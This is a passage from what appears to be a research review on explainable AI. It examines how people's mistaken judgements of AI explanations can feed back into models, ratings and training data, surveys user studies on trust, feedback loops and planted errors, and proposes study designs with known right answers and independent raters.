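The most informative comparison is *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), a set of three experiments by some of the researchers who ran the earlier study with faces. Participants estimated a system's accuracy after each of three rounds, while its actual accuracy stayed at 80%. In the first experiment, 107 people again judged boxes around faces, and by the third round they thought the system had become less accurate.

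In the other two experiments, the system decided whether a passage came from a textbook on history or on computer science, and showed the five words that had contributed most to its decision. This time people thought the system was getting better. In the second experiment, with 144 people, estimates rose with each round. The third experiment, with 94 people from a computer science department, varied the order of the passages to make sure the rise was not due to easier passages coming last. Estimates were again higher in the third round than in the first.

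Participants also rated how relevant the five words were. In the third experiment, these ratings rose between the first round and the last, although the quality of the explanations had not changed. The ratings rose whether or not people had given the system feedback, so the effect was not limited to people who thought it was learning from them. This is close to what the circularity argument predicts, and Honeycutt and colleagues suggest a similar cause, that people adjusted their mental models to be more accepting of the system's reasoning.

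The researchers had altered the system so that it consistently mistook "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" for signs of a history book. But they averaged the ratings over all passages and did not test whether anyone's beliefs about these three words had changed. The computer scientists probably did not come to think of hardware as a historical term. The higher ratings could also mean that people became more lenient as they got used to the task, or put less effort into it. In the second experiment, the relevance ratings did not differ clearly between any two rounds.

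Participants in the text experiments could check the system's answers, because almost anyone can tell a passage about computers from one about history. The researchers again excluded the few who could not. Yet the remaining participants became more favourable towards the system and, in the third experiment, towards its explanations. Knowing the right answer did not help them judge the explanations, because there is no agreed list of the five most important words in a passage. With the boxes, participants could judge both the answer and the explanation by where the face was.

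The hypothesis therefore needs to be narrower: people can catch a wrong explanation when they can check the explanation itself without too much effort. This would also separate the doctor's two problems. A laboratory test can show that a diagnosis was wrong, but no test of a single patient can show whether the age entry should have been red.

Even the narrower version has exceptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes an experiment in which people assessed claims with the evidence in front of them. Some reported that the explanations helped them spot errors in the AI's logic, especially where explanation and evidence disagreed. But the kind of explanation made no difference to how often people followed wrong advice. As in the logic puzzles, people who were able to check the AI's reasoning did not always check it well.

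None of these studies varied only whether people could check what they were shown. Honeycutt and colleagues point out that their face and text tasks were separate experiments, and that a box around a face is less an explanation than part of the answer. Ford and Keane (2022) came closer in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*. They showed 96 people an AI's classifications of handwritten digits, with similar examples as explanations. The digits were either familiar or from Kannada, a southern Indian language that most people elsewhere cannot read. Familiarity strongly affected how correct people thought the classifications were and how helpful they found the explanations. But the errors were in the classifications, not the explanations, and the two sets of digits differ in more than familiarity.

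A proper test would show everyone the same incorrect explanations of the same cases and give a randomly chosen half a way to check them. Until someone runs that test, the good results with faces are a reason to expect that people will notice errors in similar tasks. They are a much weaker reason to trust a doctor's judgment of heatmaps, because the doctor has nothing comparable to check them against.

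## How mistaken judgements feed back into models and research

A mistaken judgement about an AI explanation can reinforce itself only if it changes what later users see. If a doctor wrongly approves a heatmap and nobody acts on the approval, the mistake goes no further. A judgement can affect later users in three ways: users' corrections retrain the model, ratings decide which explanation method developers keep or how they tune it, or experts let a changed belief influence new data and hypotheses.

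### Corrections that retrain the model

Explanatory interactive learning is the clearest case, because the user's opinion goes straight into the training data. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, introduced it with an algorithm called CAIPI, which repeats these steps:

1. The algorithm selects a case that should be informative, often one the model is unsure about.
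2. The model predicts a label, and an explanation method such as LIME marks the features behind the prediction.
3. The user checks both. If the label is wrong, the user supplies the right one. If the label is right but the explanation looks wrong, the user lists the marked features that they believe are irrelevant.
4. For each listed feature, the algorithm makes copies of the case in which that feature has a different value but the label stays the same.
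5. The model trains again with the copies included, which teaches it to ignore the feature.

Teso and Kersting tested this on 70,000 pictures of fashion products. Each picture had a small patch in one corner. The patch's shade indicated the label in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. Without corrections, the model classified 48% of the test pictures correctly. Adding one altered copy of each training picture as a correction raised this to 82%.

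A program, not a person, supplied these corrections, and they were always correct and complete. The only people in the study were 17 students who answered a questionnaire about whether a model had learned a rule.

Another experiment by Teso and Kersting suggests how a mistaken correction could affect a model. In a set of small coloured images, two different rules always gave the same answer, so the labels could not show which rule was right. Teso and Kersting corrected the model according to one rule in one run and the other rule in a separate run. One type of model moved towards whichever rule the corrections followed, while another type hardly responded. When the data fit more than one rule, the user's belief can determine which one the model learns, and good accuracy on similar data would not reveal that the user was wrong.

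A doctor who has come to believe that age matters would not correct the red entry. In CAIPI, users make no correction when they accept both the prediction and the explanation, so the model would keep using age and the heatmaps would keep showing it.

With a suppressor, though, the better-informed doctor may harm the model more. A doctor who knows that age is unrelated to the disease would list it as irrelevant, and the retrained model could then stop correcting blood pressure for age. This would make it less accurate, as removing the noise feature did in the worked example. The misled doctor would leave age in and keep the more accurate model, but would still wrongly believe that age is related to the disease.

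Recent work still tends to simulate the user. In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) used 1,830 photographs of men and women, and each person's outline in place of a user's corrections. In the setting where the heatmaps fitted the outlines best, the overlap score rose from 0.32 to 0.50, but accuracy fell from 74.6% to 66.1%. A gentler setting raised accuracy slightly, to 75.4%, and barely changed the overlap. The outlines also included clothing, so a model that judged gender by clothes could still have scored well on overlap.

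Pesenti and colleagues had real people correct explanations, but no model learned from the corrections. Real users may also come to like a system because it has learned their opinions. Honeycutt and colleagues note that in earlier studies where giving feedback increased trust, the tasks were fairly subjective and the feedback brought the model closer to the user's own mental model.

### Ratings that choose or train explanations

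Developers can also turn ratings into an automatic score. In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) collected 633,000 ratings of image explanations from 24 people and trained a program to predict them. They then chose and tuned explanations using its predictions for one question, whether the explanation matched how the rater would have explained the class. That question measures agreement with the rater's beliefs almost directly.

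Kazmierczak and colleagues first had the program pick the best-scoring heatmap for each image from a range of methods. The chosen heatmaps had an average faithfulness score of 0.063, compared with 0.058 across all the methods. They conclude that developers can please users without making explanations less faithful. This is weak reassurance, since both scores are close to zero and faithfulness metrics are themselves flawed.

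They then altered a method called RISE, which covers parts of an image at random to see how the classifier responds. The new version weighed that response against the predicted rating. When only the predicted rating counted, the heatmaps began to highlight some areas for no good reason and leave out others. Kazmierczak and colleagues warn that an explanation method tuned only to preferences would neglect how the model behaves.

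A program like this also keeps reflecting its raters' beliefs as they were when they gave their ratings. If the 24 people shared a mistake and later corrected it, the program would still reward explanations that repeated it.

Other researchers change the model so that its heatmaps look better. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to fool the model, and with a version that added smoothing. Average trust ratings were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, respectively. Participants praised the smoothed heatmaps for having less noise and fitting the object better, but a heatmap that fits the object is misleading if the model relies on the background.

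*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of what developers lose by tuning explanations to preferences. People read short social media posts and judged whether a person or an AI had written them. A language model wrote explanations that hinted at what to look for without giving a verdict. The researchers trained one version of the model on 18,891 choices people made between pairs of explanations. They trained another to write explanations that would lead readers to the right answer, using a program that predicted readers' decisions from 21,263 earlier ones.

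The first version met its own goal, since people preferred its explanations to ordinary ones 62.2% of the time. But readers who used them were right only 54.0% of the time, compared with 50.2% for readers with no explanation and 63.8% for readers with explanations from the version trained on decisions. The website did not run all the versions at the same time, so the comparison is a little less reliable.

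People's preferences had little to do with whether an explanation pointed to the right author. When one explanation of an AI-written post pointed to an AI author and the other to a human, people chose the one pointing to an AI 50.8% of the time. Length influenced their choices more, and they chose the longer explanation 58.7% of the time when it had over 50 more words. But the author an explanation pointed to made a large difference to their decisions about who wrote the post. In the earlier data, readers judged AI-written posts correctly 65.3% of the time when the explanation pointed to an AI and 37.3% when it pointed to a human.

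"Wrong" here means misleading about the text, not about the model. Shu and colleagues did not test whether earlier explanations had changed anyone's beliefs, and the results don't depend on such a change.

### Beliefs that enter records and hypotheses

A changed belief can also reach the next model through its training data. Suppose a disease affects 200 of 1,000 older patients and 200 of 1,000 younger ones. Doctors who have come to believe from heatmaps that old age makes the disease less likely look for it less carefully in older patients and miss 20 cases. The records then show 180 cases among older patients and 200 among younger ones.

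Age is still unrelated to the disease, but it is now associated with the recorded diagnosis, so a model trained on these records can use age to predict the label. If researchers treated the recorded diagnosis as the target, a heatmap that marks age would satisfy the statistical association property. Checking the explanation against the data would no longer expose the error, because the data now contain the doctors' mistaken diagnoses.

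Haufe and colleagues worry more about science, where they argue that circular reinforcement ultimately harms discovery and theory building. Experiments are a good defence, since a scientist who suspects that a suppressor causes a disease can test the idea and find no effect. The defence fails if the scientist only applies the same explanation method to another dataset, where the suppressor is likely to stand out again.

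### An AI trained on biased judgements

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested a loop of this kind in experiments with 1,401 participants. The experiments used AI judgements, not AI explanations.

In the main task, people saw 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad. Fifty people made 5,000 of these judgements, and the researchers trained a neural network on their answers. A new group of 50 did the task first alone and then with the network. In each round with the network, they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer, and could change theirs. Another group did the same but saw other people's answers instead of the network's.

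| Who judged the faces | Share judged "more sad" |
|---|---|
| First group of people | 53.1% |
| AI trained on their answers | 65.3% |
| New people, before using the AI | 49.9% |
| The same people, on average while using the AI | 56.3% |
| The same people, in the last of six blocks | 61.4% |
| People with human partners, before | 50.6% |
| The same people, on average with human partners | 51.5% |

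The figures for people are based on their first answers. They gave these before seeing the AI's answer for that set of faces, so the rise shows carry-over from earlier sets, not copying. The small rise with human partners could easily be due to chance.

People learned more from the AI partly because its answers were more biased and partly because they knew it was an AI. When the researchers told another group that the AI's answers came from a person, the share in the last block reached only 55.3%.

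The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were noisy. People were right only 63% of the time, which left the network little to learn except their slight preference for "more sad". When the researchers trained it on correct labels, with just enough switched to create a 3% bias, its bias was also 3%. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it classified every set as "more sad".

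An accurate AI had the opposite effect. In another task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots went to the right. After they worked with an algorithm that was always correct, the average error in their own estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm that consistently overestimated the percentage made their own estimates drift upwards. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although both had influenced them equally.

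Glickman and Sharot studied one cycle of the loop. They did not retrain the network on the answers of the people it had influenced or test how long the influence lasted.

### When an error persists and when it grows

A simple formula, offered only as an illustration, separates an error that stays from one that grows. Let *e* be the size of the error in people's judgement. A system trained on their judgements returns *a* times that error, and people then close a fraction *k* of the gap between their own judgement and the system's. Their new error is

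e + k(ae − e) = e × [1 + k(a − 1)]

If the system copies people exactly, *a* is 1 and the error stays the same, however much people learn from it. If *a* is 1.5 and *k* is 0.2, the error grows by 10% a round and more than doubles in eight rounds. The error can keep growing because each round retrains the system, whereas in the earlier illustration of agreement the explanation never changed, so the doctor's belief could only approach it.

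Laboratory results can provide outside correction. If they remove a fraction *c* of the remaining error after each round, the error is also multiplied by (1 − *c*). The table starts with an error of 3 points and uses *k* = 0.2 throughout.

| System | Error multiplied each round by | Error after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the error (a = 1) | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| Exaggerates it (a = 1.5) | 1.10 | 7.8 |
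| Exaggerates it, with outside correction (c = 0.2) | 0.88 | 0.8 |
| Makes no error (a = 0) | 0.80 | 0.3 |

If a model copies an error without amplifying it, any regular correction will eventually wear the error down. If the model amplifies the error by a factor *a* of 1.5, the correction has to remove more than about 9% of it each round. Glickman and Sharot's network returned about five times the human bias, and with that much amplification the correction would have to remove more than 44% each round. The correction must also come from a source the error has not affected.

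Errors in explanations seem more likely to persist than to grow. A hospital that keeps an explanation method because doctors approve of it will see the same error again. The error would grow only if something exaggerated the doctors' beliefs, such as a method tuned too hard to their ratings. The formula also leaves out errors the method makes by itself, such as highlighting a suppressor.

### The closest study to the whole circle

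None of the studies discussed here has followed the whole circle of reinforcement with AI explanations. *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (2020) comes closest, because its participants saw explanations from a model that was learning from their answers. They judged whether a customer earned more than 80,000 dollars a year. One group saw the model's prediction and a bar chart of the features behind it, and the model retrained after every answer. A participant's mistake could therefore affect the next explanation that participant saw.

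*Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023) reports that explanations helped people who knew the subject well to give better labels. Explanations also made people who knew little about the subject more inclined to agree with the model when it was wrong, but this did no statistically significant harm to what the model learned.

Each participant in the experiment gave only 20 answers to a model that was just starting to learn and 20 to another that had already learned from 200 correct labels. After every ten answers, participants also found out how many of theirs matched census data, which gave them some outside correction. The researchers planted no error in the explanations that they could later look for in participants' beliefs. The experiment therefore can't show what would happen over thousands of answers if the model kept making the same mistake and nobody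 had census data to check against.

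## Study designs that build in a known right answer

The census data in that experiment could reveal participants' mistakes because it did not depend on what anyone believed. Likewise, a study can detect a wrong explanation only if the right answer is determined independently of participants' beliefs.

Suppose the hospital created artificial patient records in which the disease was related to blood pressure but not to age. It would then know that a doctor who called age a sign of the disease was wrong, however many colleagues agreed. These records would have a known right answer, which is a correct explanation that researchers fix in advance by how they build the data or the model.

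### Data with known important features

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) builds a benchmark from tetrominoes, the four-block shapes in Tetris. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels and contains a T, an L or both on a noisy background, and a model must assign it to one of two classes. In the simplest version, a T near the top left means one class and an L near the bottom right the other. In a harder version, the shape can appear anywhere and in any of four rotations. In another, both shapes are always present, and the class depends on whether they differ from the background in the same direction. The important pixels are always those where the shapes are or could be, so an ideal heatmap would highlight only those pixels.

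The background was independent noise in every pixel, smoothed noise, or a photograph. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels share noise, so a background pixel next to the T carries information about the noise on the T itself. This makes the background pixel a suppressor variable.

The researchers trained three kinds of model on these images and made the shapes visible enough for the models to reach at least 80% accuracy. They scored 16 explanation methods, partly by how much of the total importance fell on the correct pixels. For comparison, they also scored four heatmaps made without using the model: two from edge detectors, one random, and one that was the image itself.

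The results varied so much that Clark and colleagues could not name a best method. Smoothed noise usually made the heatmaps worse, as one would expect if suppressors distort them. With smoothed noise, one of the edge detectors, which ignore the model, beat nearly all the explanation methods when the shapes moved around and when the class depended on both shapes together. That is a bad sign for methods that are supposed to explain the model. Two methods designed partly to handle suppressors did well in the simplest version but less well when the shapes moved.

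The benchmark covers only the first step of the circularity argument, which is whether explanation methods make consistent errors. Clark and colleagues warn that misleading heatmaps could reinforce false beliefs when people and computers work together, but the benchmark involved no people, so it can't show whether anyone would believe the heatmaps.

In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) showed 240 participants computer-generated pictures of two invented animals, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in whether one pair of legs is further in or further out. They also made colour a clue when the leg position was ambiguous, with Stretchies more likely to be red and Peekies blue. The shape of the animals' blocks was also related to the leg position, but it didn't help in the ambiguous cases. The background and the animal's posture were unrelated to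 the answer.

Participants saw explanations of a model trained on these pictures, then said which attributes were relevant to its decisions. One group saw only 50 pictures, sorted by how sure the model was about each. A second group saw how a picture would have to change for the model to give a different answer, and a third saw visual concepts extracted from inside the model. People did better with the sorted pictures than with the concepts. The altered pictures were about as useful overall as the sorted ones, although they helped people judge some attributes more accurately.

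In this design, researchers measure participants' beliefs and check them against the data and the model. Sixt and colleagues asked participants about attributes rather than whether they approved of the model, because people in their pilot studies called a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

This kind of test also has to include irrelevant features, or a participant who called everything important would get full marks. *Two4Two* (2021) reports a pilot with 30 people in which 83% recognised that the model used the position of the limbs, while 43% found one planted bias and 47% found the other. The pilot also included two irrelevant features, and 90% and 83% of participants, respectively, correctly said that the model did not use them.

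Participants have no beliefs about Peekies before the experiment, and those in the study by Baer and colleagues had none about its random curves. This makes the results easier to interpret, but it leaves out the experts whose beliefs cause the problem. To study circular reinforcement with invented animals, researchers would first have to teach participants a false belief by showing them wrong explanations, and then test whether they could still recognise a right one.

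### Planted wrong explanations

Researchers can also damage some explanations on purpose and count how often people object to them. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Critical or Compliant?* with 800 participants, who each read one explanation. Each explanation gave step-by-step reasoning for an AI's judgement of whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. The researchers left some explanations intact and damaged others by removing a step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail about the scene. They did not test whether any of the explanations described how the model actually reached its judgement.

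Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the AI's judgement and how much they would trust it to make similar ones.

| Explanation | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

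People overlooked about three in five of the missing steps. Park and colleagues also found that missing steps were the most common fault in unaltered explanations from six AI models. A study that planted only contradictions would therefore have overestimated how well people catch errors in practice.

People who agreed with the judgement or trusted the AI were less likely to report an error. Park and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people check less carefully when they like the conclusion. But finding an error could also have lowered people's trust in the AI, as it should. The effect of tone is clearer because the researchers assigned it at random. People reported fewer errors when the explanation used confident wording such as "obvious" or "without doubt", but their agreement and trust hardly changed.

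The figure for intact explanations matters as much as the others, since a person who objected to everything would catch every planted error. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) shows how accepting answers too readily can also distort a result. It tested 14 AI models, not people, as judges. Plausible explanations made the models reject right answers less often, by about 11 percentage points, but reduced their rejection of wrong answers by a similar amount. The models became more lenient without clearly getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A researcher who looked only at the right answers would have concluded that the explanations helped.

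Researchers could test circular reinforcement quite directly by repeatedly planting the same false explanation, such as age marked in red, among correct ones and seeing whether doctors objected to it less and less. Park and colleagues' experiment can't show this because they gave each participant only one explanation, to keep earlier ones from influencing the answers.

### Sham explanations as a control

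People may respond well to an explanation just because they received one. In an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and co-authors, someone asked people at a library photocopier for permission to go first to copy five pages. People agreed 60% of the time when they heard no reason, 94% when the person claimed to be in a rush, and 93% when the reason was just that the person had to make copies.

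Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) looked for the same effect in an app that recommends meals, in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They asked 30 people to plan meals for their mother, who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations. Another ten saw sham explanations, for example that they should enter her age, weight and height because the algorithm used them. The last ten saw real explanations, which described how the algorithm used these details to calculate figures such as a minimum calorie intake.

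On four of the five questions about trust, the median answer was 3 out of 5 without explanations and 4 with sham ones. The group with real explanations answered similarly to the sham group. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, compared with four people in each of the other groups.

The groups were very small, and all the participants had a background in IT. The sham explanations also weren't quite empty. Like the real ones, they included a claim that the recommended meal would give the best result, which may have persuaded some participants to choose it. Eiband and colleagues conclude that researchers should compare real explanations with sham ones as well as with none, because otherwise they can't tell whether an effect comes from what the explanation contains. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, likewise recommends a control group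 without explanations and, when a study compares explanation methods, a control group with other explanations, such as random ones.

The chess experiment by Shymanski and colleagues shows why it helps to compare useful explanations with both sham explanations and no explanations. Participants practised chess puzzles with an assistant, then solved new ones alone. A sham explanation might describe a move as "the most advantageous", while a useful one pointed out that the pawn would attack the king and the rook at once. Without the assistant, average scores fell by 21% after sham explanations and by 7% after none, and rose by 2% after useful ones. On the new puzzles, the useful-explanation group did significantly better than the sham group, but not significantly better than the group that saw no explanations.

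Test errors in Shymanski and colleagues' pension experiment followed the same pattern. With only a sham group for comparison, the researchers could not have told whether the useful explanations helped or the sham ones did harm.

Sham explanations don't always persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to tell winners of the Eurovision Song Contest from losers with the help of an AI. People who saw plausible explanations that did not reflect how the AI worked were less likely to follow its advice. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. An absurd sham may therefore reduce people's trust and make a real explanation seem better than it is by comparison. To be a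 fair control, a sham should look like a real explanation.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested written explanations of energy forecasts on language models instead of human readers, and included a sham control. The explanations made the models more confident but no more accurate. Results from the sham control suggest that the extra confidence came from the presence of text, regardless of its content.

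A sham control can show that the content of an explanation makes a difference, but not that the content is right. A doctor who has been misled by an incorrect explanation into looking for age would presumably prefer a heatmap with age in red to one with random entries in red, so the incorrect explanation would beat the sham.

### Belief bias and models that people cannot guess

Even with a known right answer, a test can fail if people reach that answer without using the explanation. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) studied this problem in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*. Belief bias is the tendency to judge a statement by one's existing beliefs instead of its logic. For example, "all birds are animals" and "no animals can fly" together imply that no birds can fly. The same argument about cats is equally valid, but people are more likely to reject the one about birds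 because its conclusion is harder to believe.

Time pressure strengthens belief bias, which is a particular concern in online experiments where people earn more by working faster. Belief bias can also make an explanation method look better than it is when people predict a good model's output from what they already know. Hase and Bansal tried to control for this problem.

González and colleagues therefore added models that people could not predict in this way. The models answered questions about short Wikipedia passages by selecting words from the passage. One model was good, and the researchers had trained another to select the first occurrence in the passage of the question's last word. Asked "When was the Latin version of the word Norman first recorded?", the weak model would answer "recorded" instead of "9th century". The researchers also used passages with added sentences that tend to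 mislead models but not people.

In the first experiment, 123 people tried to select the same words as the model, and saw its answer after each attempt. Some saw no explanation. Others saw highlights on the ten words ranked most important by one of two methods, gradients or integrated gradients. The table shows how often people predicted the model's answer, leaving out each person's first 15 attempts as practice.

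| Model and passages | No explanation | Gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, ordinary passages | 45% | 79% | 84% |
| Good model, misleading sentences | 38% | 49% | 52% |
| Weak model, ordinary passages | 16% | 69% | 58% |
| Weak model, misleading sentences | 12% | 72% | 63% |

In the usual test, which uses the good model and ordinary passages, integrated gradients did better than gradients. With the weak model, gradients did better by 9 to 11 percentage points. People who saw no explanations never worked out the weak model's simple rule. On ordinary passages, they chose the true answer 48% of the time, three times as often as they chose the weak model's answer.

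In the second experiment, another 48 people saw highlights from two models side by side and chose the model they thought would perform better in general. When choosing between the good model and the weak one, they were right 89% of the time with gradients and 95% with integrated gradients, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers then replaced the weak model with a mediocre one, which made more mistakes than the good model but still answered sensibly. People were still right 85% of the time with gradients, but only 52% with integrated gradients, when guessing would give 50%.

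Participants' comments suggest why. When they compared the good and mediocre models using integrated gradients, half their comments were complaints that the highlighted words were irrelevant, versus about 15% for gradients. González and colleagues point out that integrated gradients may still describe the models more faithfully, and that engineers might make better use of them. The experiments had a known right answer for what each model would say and for which model was better, but not for which words should have been highlighted. Some of the success in the first experiment may also have come from highlights that included the answer.

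People came to these experiments already holding the beliefs being tested, such as what counts as a sensible answer. But the method should work just as well for beliefs picked up from explanations. To find out whether a doctor has learned to overrate age, researchers could build a model that ignores age and ask the doctor to predict its output. If the doctor kept expecting higher estimates for older patients, even with correct heatmaps on the screen, that would reveal the belief.

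### Objections to planted answers

A model may not use the feature that the researchers planted. For example, it could classify tetrominoes by one corner of the T, and a heatmap that marked only that corner would correctly show what the model used. One of the scores in *XAI-TRIS* allows for this, because it penalises a heatmap for marking pixels outside the planted feature but not for leaving out pixels inside it. Sixt and colleagues checked their model directly by changing one attribute at a time in otherwise identical pictures and recording how often the model's answer flipped. It flipped in 41.7% of cases when they changed the legs, 7.1% for colour, 3.9% for block shape and 2.6% for the background.

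Block shape came surprisingly close to the background, which was supposed to be irrelevant, so the researchers also checked whether each attribute shifted the model's output in a consistent direction. A straight line explained 75% of the variation in the model's response to colour, 31% for block shape and less than 1% for the background. Block shape influenced the model, but a participant who called it irrelevant would have been only slightly wrong. Without these checks, the researchers would have had to assume that the model had learned whatever they put in the data.

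After checking the model, researchers still have to decide what counts as a correct explanation. *XAI-TRIS* treats any importance assigned to a suppressor as an error, which would be the wrong standard for a developer who only wants to know which inputs the model uses.

Results from artificial data may also fail to carry over to real tasks. Clark and colleagues advise caution about their results for moving shapes, because the shapes had to stand out more than objects usually do in real pictures. They also admit that a benchmark could lead people to reject a method that works well in practice. Gjølbye and colleagues repeated the comparison on brain scans with artificial lesions, which are closer to medical images and have less distinct edges. The edge detectors that had done well on tetrominoes lost their advantage.

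Haufe and colleagues accept that benchmarks can only partially validate a method, since no set of artificial data covers every real situation. They consider benchmarks more useful for finding failures, which seems right. If a method highlights irrelevant pixels in a simple image with a known right answer, its users have little reason to trust it on a brain scan. A good score on the simple image is much weaker evidence of how the method will perform on the scan, which may cause problems that the image does not.

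A planted answer covers only the errors that the researchers thought of. Participants in the Peeky experiment could reject only the attributes on the researchers' list, and Park and colleagues planted three kinds of fault. Mathematical analysis, which Haufe and colleagues recommend wherever possible, can help because a proof about an explanation method applies to all data of a certain kind, not just to the examples someone built. But a proof also starts from a definition of correctness, and may miss errors that the definition does not rule out.

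### Correctness before usability

Haufe and colleagues propose a process for developing explanation methods in six steps:

1. Find out what users and others affected need to know.
2. Turn these needs into formal problems and requirements.
3. Design a method that solves the problems.
4. Analyse mathematically whether the method meets the requirements.
5. Test it on suitable data with known right answers.
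6. Improve other qualities, such as robustness.

The last step also covers how well explanations fit human knowledge and how to present them to people. This order would limit the damage a mistaken judge can do. If every heatmap had passed the fourth and fifth steps before reaching the doctor, the doctor's preference could decide between two ways of presenting correct information but could no longer get a wrong explanation accepted.

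People's beliefs can still influence the first step, because it relies on interviews, questionnaires and panels. Doctors who had learned from faulty heatmaps that age matters might ask for a method that always shows the influence of age. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can formally prove that a definition matches what people need, and suggest seeking agreement among experts from different fields. Such agreement works only if the definition states what must be true of the data or the model for a feature to count as important. If the definition lists the features that experts expect to see, a method could pass every later step and still repeat their mistake. The process is also only a proposal, and Haufe and colleagues cite work that carries out individual steps but no explanation method that has gone through all six.

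## Study designs that keep participants' judgement independent

A known right answer can show that heatmaps have misled a doctor, but it doesn't prevent this, and many real tasks have no such answer. Researchers can also keep the doctor's judgement independent of the heatmaps. For example, a hospital could ask its doctors to list the signs of the disease before it installs the heatmaps, or ask doctors from another hospital to judge the heatmaps.

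The table lists six protections and the step of the circularity argument that each one affects. No experiment has tested any of them against the whole process. Researchers have tested some with AI advice or AI summaries, and general principles of experimental design support the others.

| Protection | What it does | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Recording people's own answers first | Provides a yardstick from before their beliefs changed (step 3) | Tested with AI advice |
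| Unexposed raters | Keeps changed beliefs out of the verdict (step 3) | General method |
| Random order | Stops one explanation method from always setting the standard for another (step 3) | Tested with AI summaries |
| Warnings | Makes people less likely to learn the error (step 2) | Tested with AI advice |
| Tests without help, before and after | Shows whether people have learned the error (step 2) but doesn't stop them | Used with advice and with explanations |
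| Correcting people at the end | Keeps the error out of their later work and later studies (step 5) | General method, and experiments on false beliefs |

### Answers recorded before exposure

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people to judge three criminal cases from witness statements. An invented AI system also assessed each case without giving explanations, and its assessment of the third case contradicted the statements. Among people who gave their own verdict before seeing the AI's, 66.2% judged the third case correctly, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the AI's verdict first.

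Recording an answer before people saw the AI's assessment preserved their independent judgement, but it did not stop the assessment from influencing them afterwards. People who had judged first then saw the wrong assessment and could confirm or change their answer. Only 43.2% of them then gave the right verdict, compared with 34.2% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Few people in either group adopted the AI's verdict outright. Of the 150 participants, 25 did so and 58 gave the right verdict, so the other 67 must have chosen the middle option, a "medium" probability of guilt. A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases had a similar result. Researchers who want an independent judgement should therefore use the first answer and ignore the revised one.

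Explanations of earlier cases can also influence a participant's first answer. By the ninth case, participants had already seen the AI assess eight others, much as a doctor may have learned from earlier patients' heatmaps. To rule this out, researchers need to collect all the first answers before showing anyone an explanation.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first working alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. Wrong advice led experts to abandon a correct first estimate at a rate of about 7%, and their final answers depended slightly more on their own first estimates than on the AI's. Because everyone worked alone first, some of the change could have come from seeing the images a second time.

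Such a break, called a wash-out period, gives people time to forget individual images. A doctor who has used the heatmaps for a year would still not be an unexposed rater afterwards, since people can keep a belief after they forget the cases that led to it.

Asking people to answer before they see the AI's assessment has a drawback, because they may stick to their first answer. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's assessments from the start, and eight saw them only after recording their own. Those eight changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about one in twenty of the answers on which they had disagreed with the AI. They agreed with the AI less than the other group did, whether it was right or wrong, and found it less useful. Recording their own answers first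 took no extra time, with both groups averaging just over three minutes per X-ray.

The radiologists were often wrong to keep their own answers when the AI disagreed. The AI was right about 94% of the findings and the eight radiologists about 90%, which implies that the AI was right in roughly two-thirds of the remaining disagreements. A doctor who has just written that an entry is irrelevant may be similarly reluctant to accept a correct heatmap that highlights it. Researchers could avoid this by having one group record their answers and another rate the explanations.

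### Raters who have not seen the method

An unexposed rater judges explanations without having seen earlier output of the method under test. A doctor from a hospital that never used the heatmaps can't have learned from them that age matters, so the doctor's approval is not circular. None of the studies discussed here compared exposed and unexposed raters of the same explanations, so the case for using unexposed raters is an inference.

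Choosing raters who have not used the explanation method being tested may not be enough, because several methods produce the same error about suppressor variables. A doctor who has used one of them could bring the same false belief to a test of another. Researchers should ask raters about every explanation tool they have used.

Raters also lose their independence as they work. If their beliefs moved as fast as those of the property experts in Bauer and colleagues' experiment, the gap between their beliefs and the explanations would halve after about 17 explanations and shrink by four-fifths after 40. It is safer to recruit more raters and show each of them only a few explanations.

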